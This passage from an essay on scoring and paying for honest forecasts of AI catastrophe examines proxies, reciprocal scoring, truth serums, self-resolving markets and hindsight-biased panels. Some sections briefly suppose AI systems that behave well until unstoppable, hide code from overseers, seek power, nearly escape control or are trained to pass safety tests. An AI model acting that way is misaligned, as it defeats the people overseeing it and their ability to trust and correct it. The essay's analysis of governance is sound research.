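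A separate group of experts, who were more worried about AI, found different questions informative. Their most informative question removed 14.7% of their uncertainty, but it resolves in 2070, after most of today's reporters will have retired. Their best question for 2030 removed only 1.3%. They also rated a popular question, on whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040, above several of the interview questions. Only four to six experts rated each question, so these rankings are uncertain, but they give little support to the claim that interviews produce better questions for everyone.

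Better proxies would also not soon settle the disagreement between worried experts and sceptics. In the adversarial collaboration, the participants' estimates implied that one of the best questions for 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

If people who forecast smaller events well also tended to give similar estimates of extinction risk, a regulator could use their scores to decide whom to believe. So far there is no sign that they do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

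With only 38 questions, luck affects each person's score enough to hide a moderate correlation. Some questions also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture, which may reveal little about a person's judgment of AI. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions reward people for assuming that nothing unusual will happen, just as another year without a catastrophe does.

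The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI itself. Across four tests of AI progress, they had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters again underestimated progress more than experts did over the following 18 months. This gives some reason to trust the experts' higher estimates of extinction, because faster progress probably means more danger. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. But a fivefold difference is far too small to explain why the two groups in the adversarial collaboration disagreed by a factor of 170. Most of that disagreement must be about what capable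 AI would do and how people would respond.

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (Sempere, 2023) argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Conditional questions may also require a different skill. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that those the institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional ones. Those models seemed to misunderstand what a conditional question was, so humans may not have the same weakness.

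Researchers can at least test conditional forecasting where they can observe the results. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that people can replay from a saved position after changing one thing. A forecaster's score would measure how well she predicts the effects of that change, though a game is much simpler than the real world.

Karger and colleagues have another answer to the objection that long-range forecasts are less accurate. They expect the most valuable forecasters to be those who revise their short-range estimates quickly, so that officials can adjust policy as the danger develops. Nobody would need to forecast 2100 accurately today, but this approach works only if the danger develops slowly enough for people to see it coming.

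### Catastrophes without a forerunner

An AI system might behave well until nobody could stop it, leaving no near miss to score. Abaluck (2026) warns in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that the abilities people measure may appear only after a dangerous change in an ability nobody measured.

The worried experts in the conditional trees study seem to take this possibility seriously. On average, they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 17%. Their answers imply that they would lower this to about 10% if no developer had to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050. More than half of their estimated risk would therefore remain even if that warning never came.

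The identity has a term for catastrophes without a forerunner, P(catastrophe | no proxy), and a regulator should make developers report it separately. In the worked example, such catastrophes account for 0.4 of the 2.4 percentage points. A developer that reports 0% for this term is claiming that no catastrophe will happen unless the proxy happens first, and outsiders can ask why. Using several different proxies would leave fewer catastrophes without a forerunner, but nobody could score the probability of the rest.

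A smaller disaster can also make a larger one less likely. Some forecasters in the institute's 2026 survey expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The loss of Challenger had a similar effect on the shuttle programme. A regulator who assumed that every incident raised the risk would sometimes increase the estimate when it should fall. The question about a million deaths avoids this by also requiring that the world's response fail, but experts then have to decide whether it did.

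### When the developer controls the proxy

Scoring a developer on incidents at its own laboratory gives it a reason to hide them. Suppose it honestly reports a 20% chance of an incident, and one happens. With $1 million at stake under the Brier rule, it will receive $360,000 if the regulator finds out and $960,000 if the regulator doesn't. A developer can also train a model to pass a particular safety test, which improves the proxy without making the model any safer.

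Abaluck proposes giving independent AI forecasters read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. They would predict catastrophes along with events that resolve more often, such as security incidents and the test results of unreleased models. Auditors would check that the records were complete, and a developer that deliberately hid information could face criminal charges or lose its permission to train or release models. Abaluck accepts, though, that nobody can entirely prevent a model from hiding code from the forecasters.

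A regulator could instead choose proxies that no single developer controls. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard on which four AI models forecast catastrophes. In September they gave a 0.47% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030. They also forecast the highest score any AI model would have on an index of AI capabilities in March 2027. When each assumed a high score, the forecast chance of catastrophe rose by a factor of 1.42. People can check the predicted score in March 2027, but the result won't show whether the factor of 1.42 was right. A proxy that covers the whole industry also gives little information about the safety of one developer's system.

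### What a good score certifies

A good record on proxies shows that a reporter can forecast events of that kind and has not distorted those forecasts much. If a developer reported 5% for each of eighty unrelated proxies that it believed were each 20% likely, an honest forecaster with the same beliefs would have about a 95% chance of a better total score. Real AI incidents often share causes, so a regulator would need more than eighty proxies, but it could pool questions about many systems and companies.

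If a developer repeatedly underestimates incidents at its own laboratory, a regulator has good reason to distrust the rest of its risk report, since the developer should know more about those incidents than anyone else. Accurate forecasts of incidents are much weaker evidence that its extinction estimate is honest. A developer that planned to understate the chance of extinction would still have an incentive to forecast smaller events honestly, because a good record would make its other numbers more believable.

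## Scoring forecasters against one another

Several payment schemes score a forecast of extinction by comparing it with other people's forecasts on the same day, so the sponsor doesn't have to wait to learn whether it was right. The reward doesn't depend on the catastrophe, and forecasters receive it while they can still use the money. But the other forecasts may be wrong, and a forecaster whose pay depends on them has a reason to repeat their mistakes.

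### Predicting the other team's answer

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another group. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting people with good forecasting records and dividing them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person gives a numerical forecast, and the sponsor pays her more the smaller the squared difference between her forecast and the other team's median.

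A forecaster's best report is the median she expects from the other team. This matches her own belief only if she expects the other team to reach the same number on average. Karger and colleagues argue that skilled forecasters will expect this, because their best guess at what careful, honest people will conclude is their own best guess at the truth. In their model, each forecaster does some research and gets a noisy but unbiased estimate. She cares about both the truth and the prize. Since everyone else's estimate is unbiased too, both motives lead her to report her own estimate. A larger prize also makes her research more carefully.

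The proof assumes that forecasters start with no shared opinion. Suppose everyone starts from a published figure of 1%, and one forecaster's own research, taken alone, points to 9%. She gives the two figures equal weight, so she believes 5%, and she expects other people's research to point to 5% on average. But they will average their results with the published 1%, so she expects them to say 3% if they are honest, and she should say 3% to match them. If she thinks they will reason the same way, she should say 2%, then 1.5%, and so on. Her report ends up at the published 1% if everyone cares only about the prize, and at about 3.7% if everyone cares equally about the prize and the truth.

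### Tests on questions with known answers

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions resolving at the end of the month. The questions covered COVID-19 cases, deaths and vaccinations, the oil price, the American stock market, temperatures in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes in a day. After exclusions, 1,284 participants recruited online remained. One group competed for prizes under the Brier score, and another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A third group knew that nobody would score its forecasts and a lottery would decide the prizes.

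| Payment rule | Median error, central estimate | Median error, whole range | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 43.8 minutes |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41.5 minutes |
| No scoring | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37.1 minutes |

Errors are in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, and lower is better. On the central estimate, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40), and both did clearly better than no scoring. The "whole range" column also counts the high and low values participants gave to express their uncertainty. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse there (p = 0.03).

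These results show that people will work harder to match a good panel. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because every question had an answer that the panel would soon learn. Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that the superforecasters were competing on accuracy against the real outcomes. Participants may have assumed that the panel knew far more than they did, which would make guessing the truth the obvious way to match it. Two equally skilled teams predicting each other would not have this reason to guess the truth. Participants also had no secret information about the oil price and no reason to misstate it.

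In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how 13 policies would change American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly (rank correlation 0.83), but their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. For 2020, the combined median was about 280,000, and nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021, it was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. Two teams can agree because both are right or because both have missed the same thing, and the scoring rewards them equally either way.

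### The 2022 extinction tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 tournament for questions with horizons beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The reciprocal score depended on those predictions about the two groups. On extinction from AI by 2100, anyone who predicted both groups' medians exactly (0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts) would have earned a perfect score, whether she thought the probability was 0.01% or 50%.

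Separating the two answers let participants state unusual views without losing money, but it also meant that the score gave them no direct reason to think hard about their own numbers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money rewarded other things, such as persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of smaller events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people who best predicted others' views tended to give lower risk estimates themselves. This might mean that they are also better at judging risk. However, the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may have known what their friends would say.

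The scoring did not lead the groups to agree either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. A regulator that used reciprocal scoring would therefore have to choose a panel first. It would pay for answers near 3% if it chose the experts and near 0.38% if it chose the superforecasters.

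In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call such scores a "silver standard" and advise treating them warily until they prove useful, for example by predicting accuracy on questions that resolve. They suggest pairing every slow question with one about the other team's answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, more of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. Those results will help show whether people who predict others well also predict events well several years ahead, but they won't show which group was right about extinction.

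### Paying for surprisingly common answers

The psychologist Dražen Prelec published a different method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum, which can reward a minority view. Each respondent chooses an answer from a list and predicts what share of the other respondents will choose each answer. If *x* is the share who chose her answer and *y* is the share that people typically predicted (the geometric mean of their predictions), then

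score for the answer = ln(*x*/*y*)

An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents predicted. They earn a separate payment for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

Suppose a regulator asks experts whether the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years is above 1%. Everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, and 30% do. "Yes" scores ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, and "no" scores ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. The experts who said yes earn more even though they are in the minority.

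Honesty can earn a higher score because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose the research in a field is either worrying, in which case 60% of experts privately think yes, or reassuring, in which case 20% do. Everyone starts by thinking the two equally likely. An expert who thinks yes then puts the chance that the research is worrying at 75%, and expects half of her colleagues to agree with her. Those who think no expect only a third of experts to say yes. The expert who thinks yes therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. If everyone else is honest, her expected score is 0.11 for "yes" and −0.19 for "no".

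Honesty is an equilibrium only if everyone expects the others to be honest, the respondents share a starting opinion and update it in the same way, and the group is large. The method also handles probabilities awkwardly, because respondents have to choose from a list of ranges. In one survey of energy prices that Lehmann reviews, experts scored well if they predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more. Those who predicted 26% to 50% got a negative score, which makes no sense as a measure of accuracy.

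In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers told respondents that honest answers would earn the most but did not explain the scoring, so they tested the effect of that promise rather than the formula. In one study, people asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically give away said 77%. Those who received the promise said 47%, and those who really had to give money away gave 44%. The promise clearly affects people, but it is true only if the formula's conditions hold, and a large company would have its lawyers and economists check whether they do.

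### A market that settles on its own last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows and enters a new forecast. After every forecast there is a small chance, such as 1 in 145, that the market closes. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. A trader who moved the forecast from *q*₀ to *q* receives, when the last forecast is *f*,

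*f* · ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *f*) · ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))

multiplied by a stake. This is the logarithmic score with *f* in place of a yes or no. She gains if she moved the forecast towards where it ended up.

The last trader's forecast is a useful substitute for the truth because she has seen everything the earlier traders revealed, along with evidence they didn't have. An earlier trader might try to mislead her, so the designers make sure enough people trade in between for their evidence to outweigh any false signal. The last few traders don't have enough people after them for this to work, so they receive a flat fee.

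Honesty is then an equilibrium if traders are rational, don't mind risk, start from a shared opinion and expect one another to be honest. Their evidence must also be independent given the true outcome. The number of later traders needed depends on how good their evidence is. If each gets a hint that is right 70% of the time, then by the designers' formula 45 later traders are enough to guarantee that a trader expects the last forecast to be within one percentage point of her own belief, whatever she reports. If the hints are right only 55% of the time, the guarantee takes 461 later traders. For a catastrophe that she thinks is 1% likely, an error of one point is as large as her estimate. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point takes 71 later traders with the better hints and 919 with the worse ones.

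Forecasters of extinction also tend to read the same papers and talk to the same people, so their evidence is probably far from independent. If a thousand traders have all read the same influential report, together they know little more than one of them does.

Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on their design. Lehmann found tests only of simpler markets that settle on their closing price. One such market predicted the share of black balls in an urn as well as an ordinary market did, but so many participants failed the comprehension check that they may not have noticed how the two markets differed. In another experiment, with 78 people, such markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one.

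### Collusion and agreement on zero

Any scheme that rewards agreement also rewards people for agreeing on a number they haven't thought about. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If they all say zero without doing any research, none of them can gain by changing their own answer. The same is true if they all say 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work.

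Their remedy is to include someone who always works hard and reports honestly. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna or someone like her is in the group, and that serious work would lead them all to the same answer, they can win only by doing the work. A sponsor can also hide who is on which team, require people to contribute to discussions, reward good written reasoning and use more than two teams. These measures may work for forecasters who value their reputations, but even they did not always report exactly what they believed. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 of 19 said they always had, while the other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though usually not very different.

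Lehmann describes an experiment in which online workers repeatedly played a simple game that paid them according to how their reports compared with other players' reports. They soon settled on false reports that paid more than the truth, while a group paid a flat fee was more honest. Coordination was unusually easy in this game and honesty took no effort, so the flat fee might not have the same advantage in serious forecasting.

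The self-resolving market has a better defence against lazy agreement. If every trader repeats the previous forecast, nobody earns anything from the scoring formula, because nobody has improved on that forecast. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) instead treats another person's report as a faulty reading of the outcome, estimates how often such readings are wrong and corrects the score for it. The corrected score can reward honesty even when other people are dishonest. But estimating the error rate requires many similar questions, and a regulator asking about extinction has only a few, all of them unresolved.

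AI developers would be harder to police than anonymous forecasters. There are only a handful of leading companies, their staff know one another, and all of them might prefer a low estimate of the risk. Without discussing it, they could each come to expect the others to report something close to zero.

### Setting developers' fees by survey

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using the truth serum to set how much developers pay for endangering everyone else. No insurer could cover human extinction and no court could collect damages afterwards, so Trout proposes that governments charge a compulsory fee before each large training run, the process that produces a new model. A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster. Every year or so, it would survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each disaster was for a model trained with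 a given amount of computing power. The fee would rise with the risk, and the money could pay for safety research.

The developer would pay whether or not a catastrophe followed, so the fee would affect its decisions even if the catastrophe were extinction. The fee would also be more precise than those the American government charged nuclear power stations for similar protection. Those fees depended on a plant's maximum output and gave its operator little reason to run it more safely.

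But a developer that lowers the estimated risk also lowers its own fee. Suppose the agency averages 100 answers and multiplies the result by $1 trillion of expected damage. A developer that says 1% instead of 5% reduces the average by 0.04 percentage points and saves $400 million. Trout suggests either making the truth-serum payments very large or ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. Under the second approach, its answer would affect only its competitors' fees, which it might want to raise.

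Trout would also choose mostly independent experts with nothing to gain from a low number, so that everyone expects honesty. The government would fine collusion heavily and pay whistleblowers modest rewards. It would also stop participants from surveying experts privately just before the official survey, since they could copy the results into their predictions. Trout accepts that the truth serum needs more testing. He also argues that developers could reveal how much risk their confidential work implies without revealing the work. That would be very useful to a regulator, but the scoring gives developers no reason to do it.

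### When only the developer has seen the tests

Suppose a developer's private tests suggest a 5% chance of catastrophe. Outsiders haven't seen the tests, and the developer expects their median answer to be 1%. The regulator uses reciprocal scoring and pays $1 million multiplied by one minus the squared gap between the developer's answer and the outsiders' median. The developer expects $998,400 for saying 5% and $1 million for saying 1%. Under a logarithmic version of the rule, saying 5% would cost it about $25,000. Under either rule, the developer expects to earn more by leaving its most important evidence, the test results, out of its forecast.

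Its best report would still be 1% if the tests had suggested 20%, or if they had shown that the system was almost perfectly safe. The tests can't affect what outsiders say, so they can't affect which report earns the highest reward.

Lehmann illustrates the problem with a game in which two people earn a reward if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams would find most private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But if a developer keeps its test results on its own servers, each outsider's chance of finding them is close to zero, and a larger team hardly helps.

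The truth serum doesn't get the developer to reveal its test results, though it doesn't necessarily push the developer towards the majority answer either. If outsiders predict one another's answers correctly, every answer scores about zero, so the developer can give whichever answer is best for its business without lowering its score. The truth serum works when respondents can infer something about other respondents' opinions from their own evidence, but the developer can learn only about its own system from a confidential test.

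Trout's safeguards make this worse. If most respondents are independent experts, few or none of them have seen the tests. If the agency also ignores the developer's answer when it sets the developer's fee, it leaves out the one respondent who has seen them. With $1 trillion of expected damage, a fee based on the outsiders' 1% would be $10 billion, whereas the developer's own estimate implies $50 billion.

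A self-resolving market does better in principle because later traders can see the developer's forecast and learn from it. Suppose the developer moves the forecast from 1% to 5%, with a stake of $1 million. If later traders believe it and the market closes at 5%, the developer earns about $41,000. If they ignore it and the market closes at 1%, the developer loses about $25,000. The developer profits only if the market closes above 2.5%. Traders might well believe a company that reported a danger in its own product, since it would have little reason to invent one. But $41,000 is trivial compared with the value of a licence, and the developer neither gains nor loses in the market if it leaves the forecast at 1%.

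A regulator could instead compare people who have seen the same evidence. If two of the developer's engineers had read the test results, each might expect the other to say 5%, and reciprocal scoring would then reward honesty. But if their employer wants a low number, each may expect the other to say 1%. Rival developers might have found similar dangers in their own systems, but they share the industry's interest in a low number and don't know how this developer's tests turned out.

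The regulator could also require the developer to show outsiders its test results before anyone makes a forecast. If the outsiders found the results convincing, their median would move towards 5%, and the developer would do best to say about 5% too. But the disclosure rule would already have revealed the information without the score, and the outsiders could assess the developer's report directly.

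## Expert panels that judge the estimate afterwards

Outsiders who haven't seen a developer's test results can't tell whether it reported its risk estimate honestly. An expert panel with enough time and access to the records could judge what the risk had been. The regulator would then score the developer's estimate against the panel's.

Suppose the developer reports *r*, the panel's verdict is *v*, and the regulator pays $1 million × (1 − (*r* − *v*)²) when the panel meets. If the verdict is 10%, the developer earns $990,000 if it reported 0% and $1 million if it reported 10%. It can still collect only if humanity survives until the panel meets, but this risk reduces its expected reward by the same proportion whatever it reports. The developer therefore does best by reporting the average verdict it expects if humanity survives, which is an honest report only if that average matches its own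 belief.

### Panels, historians and random samples

Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign* is one of a pair of markets that experts will settle in 2100 by judging humanity's past chance of survival. They will answer with a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible they find each probability of survival. The numbers alpha and beta set the curve's shape, and its average is alpha / (alpha + beta). If the experts choose an alpha of 10 and a beta of 1, their average probability of survival is 10/11, so the risk of extinction is 9.1%.

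The experts will know that humanity survived, which forecasters in 2024 did not. Under the standard rule for updating a Beta distribution, seeing one survival adds one to alpha, so the market subtracts one from the experts' alpha. That leaves 9 and 1, or a 10% risk. This correction is right only if the experts have updated exactly as the rule prescribes. If they have already set their knowledge aside and answered 9 and 1, the subtraction raises the risk to 11.1%. If the outcome has influenced them more than the rule prescribes, the subtraction is too small.

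Bryan Caplan is the judge in one of his own bets, which he describes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. He agrees to pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, $5,000 if, in any year by the end of 2044, Caplan finds it plausible that the world's real output was at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half. Otherwise Karnofsky pays him $1,000. Caplan has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as goods that AIs make in space for their own purposes. He has also named three people to decide the winner if he can't, though nobody pays if either man dies first.

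Karnofsky can accept these terms because Caplan has a public reputation to protect and little money at stake. Caplan will also be judging the size of an economy, which people can measure, unlike a past probability of extinction. A developer with a licence at stake would be a poor judge of its own report.

In *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson proposes contracts on today's intellectuals that pay according to how highly historians in the distant future rate those intellectuals. The historians would know which ideas had proved fruitful, and investment returns would pay for plenty of research. At 7% a year after inflation, $1 grows to about $1 million in 204 years.

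In a related proposal, Overcoming Bias' *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, historians examine only a random 1% of the works submitted. If each author contributes $10 and the money grows at 3% a year for a century, the historians can spend about $20,000 on each work they examine. Grateful historians might give everyone top marks, so Hanson would have them divide a fixed total of deserved attention among the works, so that giving one work more leaves less for the others.

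A regulator could ask historians to rank risk reports in the same way. But a commenter on Hanson's post doubted that posterity would be fair, because later generations admire the winners of historical battles. If AI has made the world rich by 2126, historians may look down on the people who warned against it. Historians would also have to judge how close humanity came to extinction, which is a big-picture question. An Econlib (2016) post argues that historians are reliable on narrow facts, because new evidence emerges and emotions cool over time, but that their consensus on the big picture is "questionable at best".

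*[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small trial of the random sampling. Forecasters predicted what a researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would conclude about claims concerning the Industrial Revolution, such as whether Britain's laws had favoured industry more than those on the Continent. She then examined a random subset of the claims. The forecasters didn't know which ones she would examine, so they had a reason to take all of them seriously. Those recruited through forecasting and effective-altruism networks scored about as well as someone who gives 70% to an event that then happens, while online crowdworkers scored about as badly as someone who gives it 5%. But Van Nostrand had seen some of the forecasters' comments before she reached her conclusions, so the forecasters may have influenced the verdicts they were trying to predict.

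A regulator with 200 risk reports could have a panel examine four of them in depth and multiply the rewards by 50, which would leave each developer's expected reward unchanged. It could also open a market on every verdict and pay the other 196 developers this year, based on the market's forecasts. But contracts on a panel that meets in 2100 will pay out only if humanity survives until then, so their prices will reflect only the verdicts traders expect in that case.

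### Why people think they knew it all along

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that it was more foreseeable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 article, Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence stating how the war had ended, which was different for each group. The table shows the results for 100 English-speaking students in Jerusalem.

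| Outcome | Average probability without an ending | Average probability from those who read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, so three of the four endings were false, but students found each ending more likely if they had read that it happened. Fischhoff repeated the test with other students and with three more events. Reading that an ending had happened raised its average probability in all 24 comparisons, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important to the students. Those who had read of a British victory gave more weight to the statement that British officers had learned caution from their defeats.

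Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, but knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. Another group guessed what students who did not know the ending had said, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high by the same measure. A panel that sincerely tries to put itself in a developer's position in 2026 may therefore still be influenced by what it has learned since, without noticing.

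Fischhoff also describes a study of how people remember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. Survivors in 2100 might likewise remember thinking extinction less likely than they had.

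Later research suggests that the bias is real but usually modest. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a 2021 study of 890 people that found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and studies from 2024 and 2025 that failed to reproduce the original result.

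### A flood that nobody thought worth preventing

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight affects judgments about a safety decision. They showed 76 Stanford students a half-hour slide show about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would cause $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

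Some students watched a planning hearing set before the first winter and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The others watched a trial set after the city had declined to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. Both groups heard nearly the same evidence, and the judge told the second group to use the probability as it had appeared before the flood.

Only 24% of the students at the hearing wanted to hire the operator, but 57% of those at the trial held the city liable for not hiring one. In one version of the trial, the judge warned the students about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. These instructions made almost no difference, since 56% of the students who heard them held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

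People in a trial are encouraged to assign blame, which may explain part of the gap. The students also answered individually, whereas a panel could discuss the evidence. But professional experience may not protect panellists much from hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 study by Oeberst and Goeckenjan, who found the same bias in professional judges' negligence rulings.

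### Good luck that looks like good judgment

A panel could estimate the past probability correctly and still treat the forecaster unfairly. Outcome bias is rating a decision or an estimate as better or worse because of a result its maker could not know. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, separated it from hindsight bias by telling people the exact probabilities. Their first experiment used 20 students and 15 medical decisions. In one case, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate.

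On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated the doctor's decision 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. The researchers questioned eight of the students afterwards. Seven said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their own ratings had depended on the outcomes.

Baron and Hershey found the same effect with gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one example, a man turned down $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he took the $200 instead. People then rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

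Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart-surgery test with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The effect was large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that outcome bias and hindsight bias operate independently, so a regulator who removed one would still have to deal with the other.

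Outcome bias would matter most under a scheme like Hanson's, in which judges grade the forecasters. If humanity survives, a developer that put the risk of extinction at 0.1% will look wise and one that put it at 10% will look alarmist, even if the judges agree that 10% was reasonable.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be useful evidence when the decision-maker knew something the judge doesn't. After a disaster, a judge can reasonably suspect that the developer had seen warning signs. Survival is also evidence that the developer's private tests were reassuring, but it is weak evidence, because humanity would probably have survived even if the risk had been 10%.

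### Near misses that feel safe

By 2100 the panel may also have records of occasions when an AI system nearly escaped control. Those records ought to raise its estimate of the past danger, but they might not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one who failed.

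In further experiments, people who had information about near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley conclude that a near miss makes people feel safer even when they don't lower their calculated probability of failure. A regulator should therefore make the panel calculate its figure and show the working, because a panel that relies on a general impression is likely to underestimate the danger.

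The description of the event also matters. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. Whoever writes the panel's briefing could therefore influence its verdict by choosing between these two descriptions.

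### Why the developer expects a low verdict

A panel can meet in 2100 only if humanity has survived. Hindsight bias will make survival seem more likely to its members than it was, and outcome bias will lead them to rate the people who predicted survival too highly. No panel can meet after an extinction, so none will make the opposite mistakes.

Fischhoff's results suggest roughly how large the error could be. In his first experiment, learning that an outcome had happened multiplied the odds people gave it by between 1.2 and 3.5, with an average of about 2. Suppose the evidence in 2026 supported a 10% chance of extinction, or odds of 9 to 1 in favour of survival. If the panel doubled those odds, it would put the chance of extinction at 5.3%. Multiplying them by 1.2 would give 8.5%, and multiplying them by 3.5 would give 3.1%. The smaller error may be more realistic, because the effect was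 weaker for outcomes that people already thought likely.

A developer that expects a verdict of 5.3% will report 5.3%. This is too low, but far more useful than the zero an ordinary scoring rule would produce. The report still depends on the evidence, and a regulator who knew the size of the bias could correct for it.

Even a perfect panel can lead the developer to report a lower risk than it believes. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that powerful AI is very hard to control. It puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 90% if so and 1% if not, so its overall estimate is 9.9%. By 2100, scientists will have worked out which case was true, and the panel will state the correct risk, either 90% or 1%.

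But if AI is hard to control, the panel will probably never meet. Control was hard in only about 1.1% of the futures in which humanity survives. The average verdict across all the surviving futures is 2.0%, so the developer's best report is 2.0%, about a fifth of the probability it believes is right. As with the geological records that only survivors can read, the most alarming evidence tends to disappear along with the people who might have used it. Manifold's subtraction of one from alpha does little to help, because it hardly changes a curve based on a lot of evidence.

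### The earthquake at L'Aquila

After a disaster that people survive, the same biases can work against whoever gave a low estimate. In the spring of 2009, small tremors worried people in L'Aquila, a town in central Italy. Six scientists and a government official discussed the danger at a meeting of Italy's Major Risks Commission. Days later, on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

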